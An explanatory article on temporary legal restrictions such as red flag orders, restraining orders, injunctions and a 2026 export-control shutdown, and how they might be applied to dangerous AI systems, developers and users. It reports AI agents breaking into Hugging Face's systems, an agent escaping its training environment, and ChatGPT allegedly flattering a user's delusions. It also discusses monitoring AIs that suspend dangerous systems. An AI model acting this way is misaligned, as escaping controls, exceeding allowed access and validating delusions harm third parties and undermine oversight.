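# Temporary restrictions on dangerous AI systems and developers

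## Legal tools for restraining dangerous people

A temporary restriction on an AI system is an order that limits the system's use, release or development for a period, after which someone must lift, renew or replace the order. It usually binds the developer, the company that trains the model and controls its release, because a program cannot receive or answer court papers. Such orders are still rare. The best known dates from June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models made by the company Anthropic. The legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on July 1.

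The law has far more practice at restraining people than AI systems. American courts disarm, exclude, hospitalise and jail people who have not been convicted of anything, based on predictions of what they might do. Legislatures and judges have developed a procedure for this over several decades, and anyone designing a restriction on AI might borrow from it.

### A firearm order from petition to expiry

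An extreme risk protection order is a civil court order that temporarily removes a person's firearms because the person appears dangerous. Laws authorizing these orders are commonly called red flag laws. Connecticut passed the first in 1999, a year after an accountant at the state lottery shot four people and then himself. According to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, five states had such a law before the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, and eight more enacted one that year. Six states, including Texas, have passed laws that block or limit the orders.

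California's statute illustrates how these laws fill a gap in police authority. In May 2014, a man in Isla Vista attacked about twenty people with guns, a knife and his car before shooting himself. Officers had contact with him before the killings, once at his mother's prompting. The sheriff's office later reported that the officers had lacked legal authority to search for or seize his weapons.

In June 2021 the US Justice Department published a model statute for states to adapt. The statute left many of the numbers blank, and the department's *Commentary for Extreme Risk Protection Order Model Legislation* (2021) records what various states had chosen.

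The petitioner is the party that asks for the order, and the respondent is the party it would bind. Under the model, a petitioner may be a police officer or state's attorney, a close relative, a member of the household, a dating partner, a health care provider who has treated the respondent, or an official of the respondent's school. States differ on who may petition, and some allow only the police. In 2018 Governor Jerry Brown of California vetoed a bill to add employers, coworkers and school staff, saying they could already go through the police or the family. By 2021 the Justice Department listed California among the states that let certain employers and coworkers petition.

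The dispute over who may petition reflects a real trade-off, because the people who see the danger first may also hold a grudge or misjudge what they see. The National Rifle Association objected that Washington's law allowed petitions from people "who have no specific expertise, and who may be mistaken". The model law sets a criminal penalty for knowingly false or harassing applications, but its only safeguard against honest mistakes is the later hearing.

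If the danger looks urgent, the petitioner first seeks an ex parte order, which a court issues after hearing only the petitioner's side. The petitioner or another witness swears to specific facts, in writing or aloud, and the judge decides the same day if possible. The facts must establish probable cause (roughly the reasonable grounds that police need for a search warrant) to believe that the respondent, if they have a gun, will pose a serious danger of injury or death to themselves or someone else. States describe the danger differently. Delaware requires an immediate and present danger, Hawaii an imminent one, and Florida a significant one. The petitioner does not have to prove that the respondent owns a particular gun. The order forbids the respondent to possess or acquire firearms, requires them to surrender any they have, and gives the time and place of the hearing.

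An order to surrender weapons warns the person holding them. In states whose laws provide only for such orders, an officer who serves one and is refused the guns may have to go back to court for a search warrant, which gives the respondent time to hide the guns or use them. Other states authorised only a warrant. Police there could search at once, but a warrant creates no continuing ban, so the respondent could buy another gun the next day. Under the model, the judge can issue the ban and the warrant together, and the police may serve the ban during or after the search.

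The hearing follows within days or weeks, and the emergency order stays in force until then. Massachusetts allows ten days, and Connecticut, Indiana and Maine allow fourteen. The respondent can contest the evidence and ask for one postponement, but the judge can rule on the petition even if the respondent does not attend. The judge considers all the relevant facts, such as past violence, threats or reckless brandishing of a gun, and may order a psychological evaluation where other law allows it. Supporters of the laws point to this hearing when opponents call the ex parte stage a denial of due process.

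States also differ on the standard of proof, or how convincing the evidence must be before a court may make the order. New Mexico and Washington require a preponderance of the evidence, which means the danger must be more likely than not. California and Maryland require clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above more likely than not but below the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. An emergency order requires less evidence than either standard, but it lasts only a couple of weeks, while the full order lasts months.

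An order made after a hearing lasts up to a year in most of these states. Illinois and Vermont set a term of six months, and Delaware extended its term from one year to five in August 2025. Police report the order to the national background check system so that a gun dealer can find out that a buyer is barred from having a firearm. A respondent who knowingly violates the order commits a crime. So does an owner who gets a seized gun back by promising to keep it from the respondent and then knowingly breaks that promise.

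While the order is in force, the respondent may ask the court once to end it early, and must then prove that the danger has passed, by the standard that applied at the original hearing. The petitioner may seek a renewal before the order expires, typically for six months or a year, and must prove the danger again. If nobody seeks a renewal, the order lapses. The time limit matters because it returns the burden of proof to the petitioner. Even a respondent who cannot prove that the danger has passed is released when the term ends, unless the petitioner proves that it continues.

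State law determines what happens to the guns. The model law has a procedure for returning guns only if they belong to someone other than the respondent. The owner must swear to ownership, promise to keep the guns away from the respondent and pass a background check. In Indiana, a person can petition for the return of seized firearms after 180 days.

### Orders that reach the person

The Department of Justice intended firearm orders to supplement two older devices, the domestic violence protection order and involuntary commitment.

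The domestic violence order has nearly the same procedure. The person in danger usually petitions in her own name. A judge can grant a short ex parte order based on her sworn statement, with a hearing to follow within weeks. The longer order may forbid contact, require the respondent to stay a set distance away or require him to leave a shared home. Federal law also bars many people under such orders from having guns, but the restrictions mostly cover only the respondent's relationship with the protected person.

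An emergency psychiatric hold takes away a person's liberty completely, but only for a very short time. In California, a police officer or an authorised clinician can send someone to a hospital for up to 72 hours for assessment. They don't need a judge's prior approval, but they do need probable cause to believe that a mental disorder makes the person dangerous or unable to meet basic needs. When the hold ends, the hospital must release the person, admit them with their consent, or start a further process with its own review.

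Civil commitment can last much longer, and the Supreme Court has required more to justify it. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Court held that a state may not simply confine someone who endangers nobody and can live safely in freedom. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Frank Addington, whose mother had petitioned for his indefinite commitment, argued that Texas should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was too weak a standard when a person's liberty was at stake. But it also doubted that a state could ever prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric judgment is fallible, so it required clear and convincing evidence. The second part of this reasoning is a little uncomfortable, because it demands less certainty on the grounds that the forecasts are poor and the state could not otherwise act at all.

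Unlike the other orders, pretrial detention applies to people whom prosecutors have charged with a crime but not yet convicted. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the government sought to detain Anthony Salerno, whom it accused of running the Genovese crime family, because he was dangerous, not because he might flee. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allowed this if the government showed, by clear and convincing evidence at a hearing with counsel and witnesses, that no conditions of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. The Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. The majority considered the detention to be regulation, not punishment, and relied on the Act's limits. It applied only to serious offences and provided for a prompt hearing, written reasons, quick appeal and a deadline for trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought that jailing people for crimes they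 might commit was incompatible with the presumption of innocence.

The required proof tends to rise with the severity of the restriction, but the psychiatric hold is an exception. It allows a person to be locked up on probable cause, the same standard that the firearm model sets for taking a gun away for two weeks. This is tolerable mainly because the hold ends after three days.

### Emergency orders in ordinary lawsuits

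Civil courts have two more general tools, which people have already tried to use against AI companies. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until the judge can hear both sides. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs it in most federal courts. Under the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 65*, which has much the same wording, a judge may issue one without notice only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can answer. The applicant's lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the court should not require it. The order expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. According to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the restrained party can move to dissolve the order on two days' notice, and the court must hold the hearing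 on a longer order at the earliest possible time.

The longer order, a preliminary injunction, follows a hearing and lasts while the lawsuit is pending. Justia's *Rule 65* allows a court to issue one only on notice to the other party. The applicant must show that it will probably win the case and will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), as Perez notes, the Supreme Court rejected a "possibility" of irreparable harm as too lenient a test.

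Private applicants, unlike the federal government, must also put up security, which is money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. Every order must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. Under the rule in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an order binds only the parties, their officers, employees and agents, and others acting in concert with them, and only if they have actual notice.

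Both orders depend on a lawsuit. The applicant needs a legal claim against the party it wants to restrain, and the order protects that claim until judgment. A firearm petitioner needs no such claim and only has to show the danger.

A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe encountered this difference in 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026), she alleges that her ex-boyfriend stalked her for months in a delusional state that ChatGPT had fed. She also alleges that he used the chatbot to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She applied for a temporary restraining order requiring OpenAI to cut off his access, keep him from opening new accounts and notify her if he tried to return. The order would be close in substance to a domestic violence order against him, but it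 would be issued against the company.

### The parts the orders share

Each of these orders starts from a warning sign, which is an act, threat or condition specific enough for a witness to swear to. A petitioner takes it to a judge or, in a psychiatric hold, acts on it directly. The evidence must meet a standard of proof. The restriction is supposed to be narrow, such as removing only a person's gun or barring contact with only one person. The order has a time limit, and someone other than the petitioner reviews it. Civil commitment fits this pattern least well, since it can continue for as long as the reviews uphold it.

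Governments have started to develop some of the same tools for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Throttling means slowing a model, or reducing its computing power or number of users, without switching it off. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order these steps in certain circumstances.

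In June 2026, the government issued an order restricting Anthropic, and it eventually agreed to terms for lifting the restriction. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the Commerce Secretary wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. However, the two sides negotiated those terms in private, and Perez points out that the government never published the order or disclosed a specific national-security finding. A firearm order, by comparison, requires sworn facts at the outset and public reasons when it ends.

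The table sketches how someone might fill each part. Most of the entries are possibilities, not existing law.

| Part | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | A model breaks out of its test environment | Outsiders find a way past a released model's safeguards | Chat records show a plan to harm a named person |
| Petitioner | A safety agency, or a company under attack by the system | A regulator or attorney general | The person in danger, or the police |
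| Standard of proof | Probable cause for the first days, then clear and convincing evidence | The same, with technical evidence from both sides | The same as for a firearm order |
| Restriction | Throttling, or loss of one tool such as internet access | Delay or withdrawal of one model | Closure of accounts and a bar on new ones |
| Time limit | Days, while engineers run tests | Weeks, renewable after a hearing | Up to a year |
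| Review and release | A retest shows that the fault has gone | An outside evaluator confirms the repair | The user shows that the danger has passed, or the order lapses |

It is hard to decide who should be able to petition for restrictions on an AI system or its developer. Firearm laws rely on people close to the dangerous person, such as a mother or a doctor, who notice a change and know whom to name. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, Hugging Face had evidence of danger but could not name a respondent, and OpenAI, which could have identified one, would have been petitioning against itself. Perez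 argues more generally that developers, deployers and users each know only part of a system's risk, and that the law provides no way to combine what they know. A petitioner list for AI would probably have to include a developer's own employees and its outside evaluators, whose roles are closest to those of the family and the doctor.

### Who has made the comparison

No published proposal appears to explicitly model an order against an AI developer on red flag laws, restraining orders or psychiatric holds. The orders and bills resemble these tools in structure, but their drafters do not seem to have drawn the comparison.

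The one explicit comparison with the restraint of dangerous people is in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), which considers whether the state could still turn off some future AI systems if the law recognised them as natural persons with a right to go on existing. Alexander and Simon conclude that it could, because the state can already quarantine, commit and detain people under due process. Their argument depends on the difference between suspending a system and deleting it. Suspension deprives the system of liberty temporarily if its model weights (the numbers learned in training) and current state are preserved, whereas deletion ends its existence and would need a justification closer to that for a death penalty.

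Their proposed procedure follows the same order as a firearm case. A trusted monitoring AI without legal personhood would disable a dangerous system once it met published indicators of risk. AI persons would also have promised to report their own dangerous tendencies. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and an agent the suspended system had chosen in advance would speak for it. The board could restore the system or keep it suspended, subject to appeal and periodic review. At those reviews, they suggest, the government should have to justify any further suspension, perhaps by showing that no new technique could fix the fault without harming the system's autonomy. Retraining would be the equivalent of compulsory psychiatric treatment.

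Alexander and Simon concede that using probabilities to identify dangerous systems in advance may be the most controversial part of the plan. They defend it with precedents such as recidivism scores, no-fly lists and the continued confinement of sexually violent offenders after their sentences end. American law has tolerated such predictions, but that does not mean they were accurate. A monitoring AI would need its own evidence of accuracy before anyone let it act alone.

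The scheme also does not apply to present-day disputes. Alexander and Simon do not think that current language models qualify as persons. They also think companies raise no similar problem, because the state can dissolve the corporations it creates. But in the cases that have actually come up, a company ordered to withdraw a product still has property and a claim to fair procedure. The state's power to dissolve the company does not settle what the government must prove before suspending one of its models for three weeks.

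Perez takes machines and industries as models instead. He asks what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop and whose knowledge counts, and works through escalators, chemical plants and railways before turning to courts and agencies. These may be closer precedents for restricting a developer, since regulators already halt companies' products on safety grounds. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it set no date for the fleet's return, and the aircraft could not fly again until the agency specified the repairs in November 2020. A firearm order, by contrast, expires on a set date unless someone proves the danger again. If neither the government nor the developer can prove much about a model, it would stay switched off under an order like the grounding but could be switched back on when an order like the firearm one expired.

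## Court orders against a user or a developer

In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man locked out of ChatGPT for about three weeks. This is probably the closest anyone has come to using a restraining order to separate a dangerous person from an AI system. The plaintiff, Jane Doe, was the man's ex-girlfriend, and he had allegedly used the chatbot to write fake psychological reports about her. OpenAI had already banned him once and let him back in, so she wanted a ban that the company could not reverse by itself.

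### The order in Doe v. OpenAI

*Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026), a request for an emergency order filed by her law firm, Edelson PC, is the fullest account of the case, but it gives only her side. It alleges that after months of heavy ChatGPT use, the man came to believe he had cured sleep apnea and that his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry. ChatGPT allegedly told him he was a "level 10 in sanity".

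In late August 2025, OpenAI deactivated the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban after what it called a careful review. The next day it restored his access and apologised for the inconvenience. In November, Doe sent OpenAI a formal notice that named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. The man later left her threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat that he sent to her and her family.

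Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On April 8 he won his release and the dismissal of the charges because the state had taken too long to transfer him from jail to the facility, a reason unrelated to how dangerous he was.

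Doe sued OpenAI the next day. Her lawyers asked the court to make the company do five things:

- cut off the man's access to ChatGPT and every other OpenAI product
- make sure he had not opened new accounts
- tell Doe if he tried to get back in
- warn the police and anyone else his chats identified as a target
- preserve his complete chat logs and give them to her.

By then, OpenAI had agreed to suspend the account and take some steps against new accounts, "pending a full review". Doe's lawyers replied that OpenAI had suspended him before.

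The legal test in California's state courts helped Doe. A judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and compares the harm she would suffer without the order to the harm the defendant would suffer with it. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker one on the other. Doe's lawyers relied mainly on negligence, since California law can hold a company responsible for exposing someone to the foreseeable conduct of a third person. They argued that OpenAI had designed a model that validated delusions, had warned nobody, and had restored the man's access after its own systems flagged him. They also argued that suspending one account would not harm OpenAI, and for the same reason asked the judge not to require a bond.

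Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on April 13. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), he ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction. He also gave the company until April 17 to hand the chat logs to Doe's lawyers. The article mentions no order to warn other possible targets. News coverage seems to have stopped there, and it is unclear what happened on May 6 or whether the account is still suspended.

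The order is weak evidence of how a judge would rule if the developer resisted. OpenAI had already suspended the accounts voluntarily, and Kahn held it to that by ordering that they "will remain suspended" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, 2026). He did not need to settle whether OpenAI had been negligent.

The application was called ex parte, but OpenAI had notice of it and took part in the hearing. The user was not a party to the lawsuit, and the court did not hear from him. OpenAI's lawyers raised his free speech rights, but the company had little reason to defend his character or dispute what Doe said he had done. The second stage, a hearing on May 6, was also between Doe and OpenAI, so the user had no automatic right to take part, unlike the subject of a firearm order. He could have asked to join the case, but a court had recently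 found him mentally unfit to stand trial.

### What cutting off one account achieves

The order's clearest benefit to Doe was that OpenAI could no longer lift the ban on its own. According to her complaint, OpenAI had restored the account in August 2025 because one member of its safety team decided the ban was a mistake. Restoring it again after April 13 would have put the company in contempt of court.

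The chat logs may have mattered as much to Doe as the suspension. Her lawyers wanted to use them to find out what the man was planning, support a further protective order against him and give the police evidence to act on. Police who carry out a firearm order can search a house, but much of the evidence in this case was on OpenAI's servers, where neither Doe nor the police could get it without the company's help or a court order.

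But the order could not reliably keep him away from chatbots. He could try to open a new account with another email address and a borrowed phone. OpenAI could look for the same payment card or device, but a careful user can change those, and strict identity checks would burden every other user. A court can still order a company to make reasonable efforts to keep someone out.

He could also switch to a competitor. Google and Anthropic were not parties to the case, so they would have had no duty to turn him away and probably would not have known to do so. Or he could download an open-weight model, whose weights are published by its developer, and run it on his own computer, where no company could suspend him.

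Firearm orders handle this problem better because they show up in the background check that a licensed dealer runs on a buyer. AI companies share no such list. To create one, somebody would have to send them the names of people a judge considered dangerous, perhaps after a hearing those people did not attend. A mistaken entry could shut someone out of tools they need for work or school.

A judge could also restrain the man himself by forbidding him, as a condition of a protective order, to use any chatbot or to use one to write about Doe. This would apply to every company's product and would give him a chance to be heard, but it would work only if he obeyed it or someone caught him violating it. Doe had already obtained an emergency protective order against him. An order against OpenAI would work without his cooperation, so a plaintiff in her position would probably want both.

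Even a suspension the user could get around might help, because a new account would start without the months of conversation in which ChatGPT had allegedly endorsed his theories, and another model might be less agreeable. But he already believed that the medical industry was out to get him, and he could see a ban as proof. Doe's lawyers argued that restoring his account had validated his delusions. They may be right, but nobody knows whether closing the account would weaken those delusions.

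Doe also wants broader court orders, according to the news site The Decoder. These would stop OpenAI from offering therapy through ChatGPT, prevent the chatbot from producing diagnostic psychological analyses of identifiable people, and require safeguards against reinforcing delusions. Such orders would protect people from users nobody has identified yet. But they would also change the product for everyone, and a judge would want far more evidence before granting them.

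### The injunction test applied to a dangerous model

In federal court, a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction against a developer has to meet all four parts of the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. OpenAI (2025) argued in a brief opposing an emergency order in a Virginia copyright case that the applicant must make a "clear showing" on every part. OpenAI was a party to the case, but its brief supports the argument with federal rulings. The test is stricter than the sliding scale that Doe's lawyers used in California.

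A plaintiff might ask a federal judge to take a model out of service because it could help people build weapons, or because its agents have broken into other companies' systems. The plaintiff would need to show that they would probably win the lawsuit, and for that they would first need a law that the developer has probably broken. The closest candidates are negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Courts have mostly applied these after somebody was hurt, and it is uncertain how they apply to a chatbot's answers or an agent's actions.

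Two other cases against OpenAI show that a request for a court order depends heavily on the type of claim. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the company's conversion to a for-profit business because Elon Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered him a faster trial (Fortune, 2025). IYO, a maker of wearable devices, had more success with a trademark claim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reports that a judge issued a temporary restraining order against OpenAI's use of the name "io" in June 2025, an appeals court upheld it, and the judge extended it as a preliminary injunction in April 2026. Stopping OpenAI from using a name is easier than stopping it from releasing a model because trademark law defines the wrong much more precisely.

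The second requirement is irreparable harm. It is easy to show that the harm would be severe, since money cannot compensate the dead, but difficult to show that it is probable enough. *Winter* requires the harm to be likely, and OpenAI's brief cites an appeals court rule that it must be "neither remote nor speculative, but actual and imminent".

The test for an injunction treats a low probability of harm as a reason to refuse, no matter how many people might die, so it fits badly with the disasters that worry AI researchers most. A model with a 1% chance of killing a million people in the next year would have an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. A stalker with an even chance of killing one person would have an expected toll of half a death, but the stalker's victim would have the better case for an injunction.

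The rule has a sensible purpose, since no judge can reliably tell a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.001% chance, and without some threshold a plaintiff could win any case by imagining a large enough disaster. But it also means courts will probably restrain a model only after a smaller accident has made a larger one look likely.

The third part of the test compares hardships. Doe could say that her order cost OpenAI almost nothing. An order to withdraw a whole model would end the developer's sales of it and disrupt every business that had built a product on it. A plaintiff would have a better chance with a narrower request, such as removing the model's internet access while the developer fixes a particular fault. Providing security for the developer's losses from a wrongful shutdown is another obstacle, since few private plaintiffs could cover them unless the judge set a very low amount.

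Finally, the order must serve the public interest, a requirement that worked against the plaintiffs in *Winter*. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's sonar training off southern California because sonar can injure whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed limits, mainly because it thought the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals. A developer would make a similar argument if the military or people defending hospitals from hackers used its model. The plaintiff could answer that the public also bears the model's risks, and the judge would then have to compare two forecasts with little evidence for either.

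### The suit to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii

A plaintiff in federal court also needs standing, which means a personal stake in the dispute that the court can do something about. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in May 2025, representing himself. He asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures, but he failed to establish standing.

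In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt said he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban. He had spent two years working with state legislators on AI bills, but the bills failed early. He said the pause should last until OpenAI restored its pledge to spend 20% of its resources on safety research, followed its own published plan for advanced AI, and reformed its governance. He also wanted safeguards against political manipulation and protections for Hawaii's culture and natural resources.

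These would have made poor release conditions. An accountant could check the 20% figure, but spending the money would not prove that ChatGPT was safe. The other conditions are too vague for a federal injunction, and Hunt and OpenAI could have argued for years over whether the company had met them.

In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* without reaching the merits because Hunt had failed to show standing. His complaint warned that AI could disrupt professional jobs and tourism, may misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and had the potential to deepen inequality. The judge quoted these passages and emphasized the words "could", "may" and "potential". Supreme Court precedent requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", and these possibilities did not meet that standard.

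Hunt also had to show that the injury would affect him personally. The judge found that he faced the same risks as every other resident of Hawaii, and that his expertise in AI safety did not give him a special right to sue. She quoted an earlier California decision about AI's risks to humanity, in which the court reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

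The third problem was that the order might not help, because other companies could keep offering similar systems in Hawaii if OpenAI left. Hunt pointed to *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though new rules would only partly address global warming. The judge replied that Congress had authorised that kind of challenge, whereas no statute gave Hunt a similar right.

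Under this reasoning, an order against any one company becomes harder to get as more companies sell a dangerous kind of model. A plaintiff could sue all the large developers together, but would still have to show a personal injury.

Timing is just as difficult. A court is likely to call the harm speculative if someone sues early, but a person who waits may already be hurt, and the usual remedy for a past injury is money. Doe was in the unusual position of having a past harm that made future harm believable, because a particular man had threatened her for months and had just left custody. She was also in state court, where the federal standing rules do not apply. The man could have moved to another chatbot, as Hunt's neighbours could have, but her requests concerned one account and one set of logs that only OpenAI controlled.

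The dismissal let Hunt refile most of his claims. According to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025), the judge told OpenAI in October to answer an amended complaint and a new request for a restraining order. A week later, Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported that the company had again argued that the feared harms were not an injury and that excluding OpenAI from Hawaii would not prevent them. The outcome of this second attempt is unclear. The September ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT was unsafe or whether, as OpenAI argued, AI safety is a political question for Congress and the president.

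### Injunction powers in state AI laws

A legislature can remove most of these obstacles by making it illegal to release an unreasonably dangerous model and authorising the state's attorney general to sue in state court, where the attorney general would not have to show a personal injury.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let the state's attorney general ask a court for an injunction to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous AI model. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden a developer to release one if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Lawmakers narrowed the bill's penalties in August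 2024, after objections that the state could punish companies before any harm had occurred, but they kept the injunction power.

SB 1047 would have supplied the legal claim that a private plaintiff like Hunt lacked. The state would have had to prove an unreasonable risk, but would not have had to wait for an identifiable victim. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, so they could have obeyed an order to do so. Judges would still have had the difficult task of deciding case by case which risks were unreasonable. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in a high-risk setting.

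SB 53, the law California eventually enacted in 2025, is much milder. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and it does not expressly allow the attorney general to ask a court to halt one.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with disclosure and reporting duties like California's. A court order enforcing these duties would normally make a company publish a document or file a report, and the model would stay in service.

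Older statutes may offer a way around this. California's Unfair Competition Law, which Doe also invokes, allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. If a developer promised in its safety framework not to release a certain kind of model and then released it, the attorney general might argue that this was an unlawful business practice. It is doubtful that a judge would accept that argument, since the legislature chose fines as the penalty in SB 53. But Florida has now begun using consumer protection law.

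### Florida's request to halt development

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. He had sued the company in June, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of shooting eight people, two of them fatally, at Florida State University in 2025. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General, 2026) names five OpenAI entities and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

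Uthmeier's motion seeks a temporary injunction, which is Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the orders he wants. OpenAI would have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting its safety, claiming it has human attributes, and letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged. It would also have to give notice before collecting data from children under 13. The most ambitious request would forbid the company to develop any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval, whereas Hunt had only wanted to keep OpenAI's products out of one state.

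Florida's evidence is much stronger than Hunt's. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the motion cites the July break-in at Hugging Face and unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. It also quotes OpenAI's leaders. Paul Christiano, a new board member, had said that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the company was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that humans could keep control of them.

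A company can't easily dismiss a danger as speculative when its own board member describes it this way. Still, a meaningful risk may be well short of a likely harm, and the earlier incidents did not cause a catastrophe. Also, if courts base orders on candid warnings, a company's lawyers may advise its executives to stop giving them.

Florida says it doesn't have to meet the full four-part test. It argues that under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, it only has to establish a "clear legal right" to relief by showing that it is likely to succeed on the merits. If the judge agrees, the state might not have to prove irreparable harm, which would be one of the hardest parts of the case.

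Florida's larger difficulty is connecting its claims to a halt in development. A law against deceiving consumers gives a judge an obvious reason to stop false statements about safety, but much less reason to stop a company from training a model that nobody in Florida has bought. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of OpenAI's agents and did not involve misled customers. Florida also pleads negligence and public nuisance, which fit the break-in better, but it would need to explain how training in another state threatens people in Florida.

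The order's reach is also in doubt. Tom's Hardware notes that injunctions under the statute are "effective throughout the state". OpenAI told the Virginia court in 2025 that it was at home only in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its main office. Florida can answer that OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Floridians, but this is a better argument for controlling sales than for controlling research in California.

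On September 25, three days before the motion, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models after an agent got out of its training environment and reached a public chatbot. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that government rules should cover the whole industry. Florida wants someone outside OpenAI to decide when training can resume while the lawsuit continues.

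As in Doe's case, the company has already stopped, and the applicant wants a court to prevent it from starting again. A voluntary promise does not always satisfy a judge. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was dropping the "io" name, but the judge in the trademark case questioned its sincerity and issued the injunction anyway. The stakes in Florida are far higher, though, and the request covers every model that OpenAI develops, including small ones that its own pause excludes.

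The press accounts do not identify the outside approver or the tests a model would have to pass. The order would need to specify both. Otherwise, OpenAI would not know how to get permission, and the approver could refuse indefinitely. The injunction could also last for years, because it would run until the end of the lawsuit. A narrower order that named the evaluator, covered only the most capable models and required a review every few weeks would be easier to defend. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, an October article in the Hindustan Times, mentions the motion but reports no ruling.

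## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without going to court. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter on a Friday afternoon, and within five hours both models were offline for every customer in the world. Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein describes this in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) as the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. One department decided on the restriction, set its terms and decided when to lift it.

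### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Because the model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations, which use it to repair their own systems. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its release, and Anthropic says the US government approved the release.

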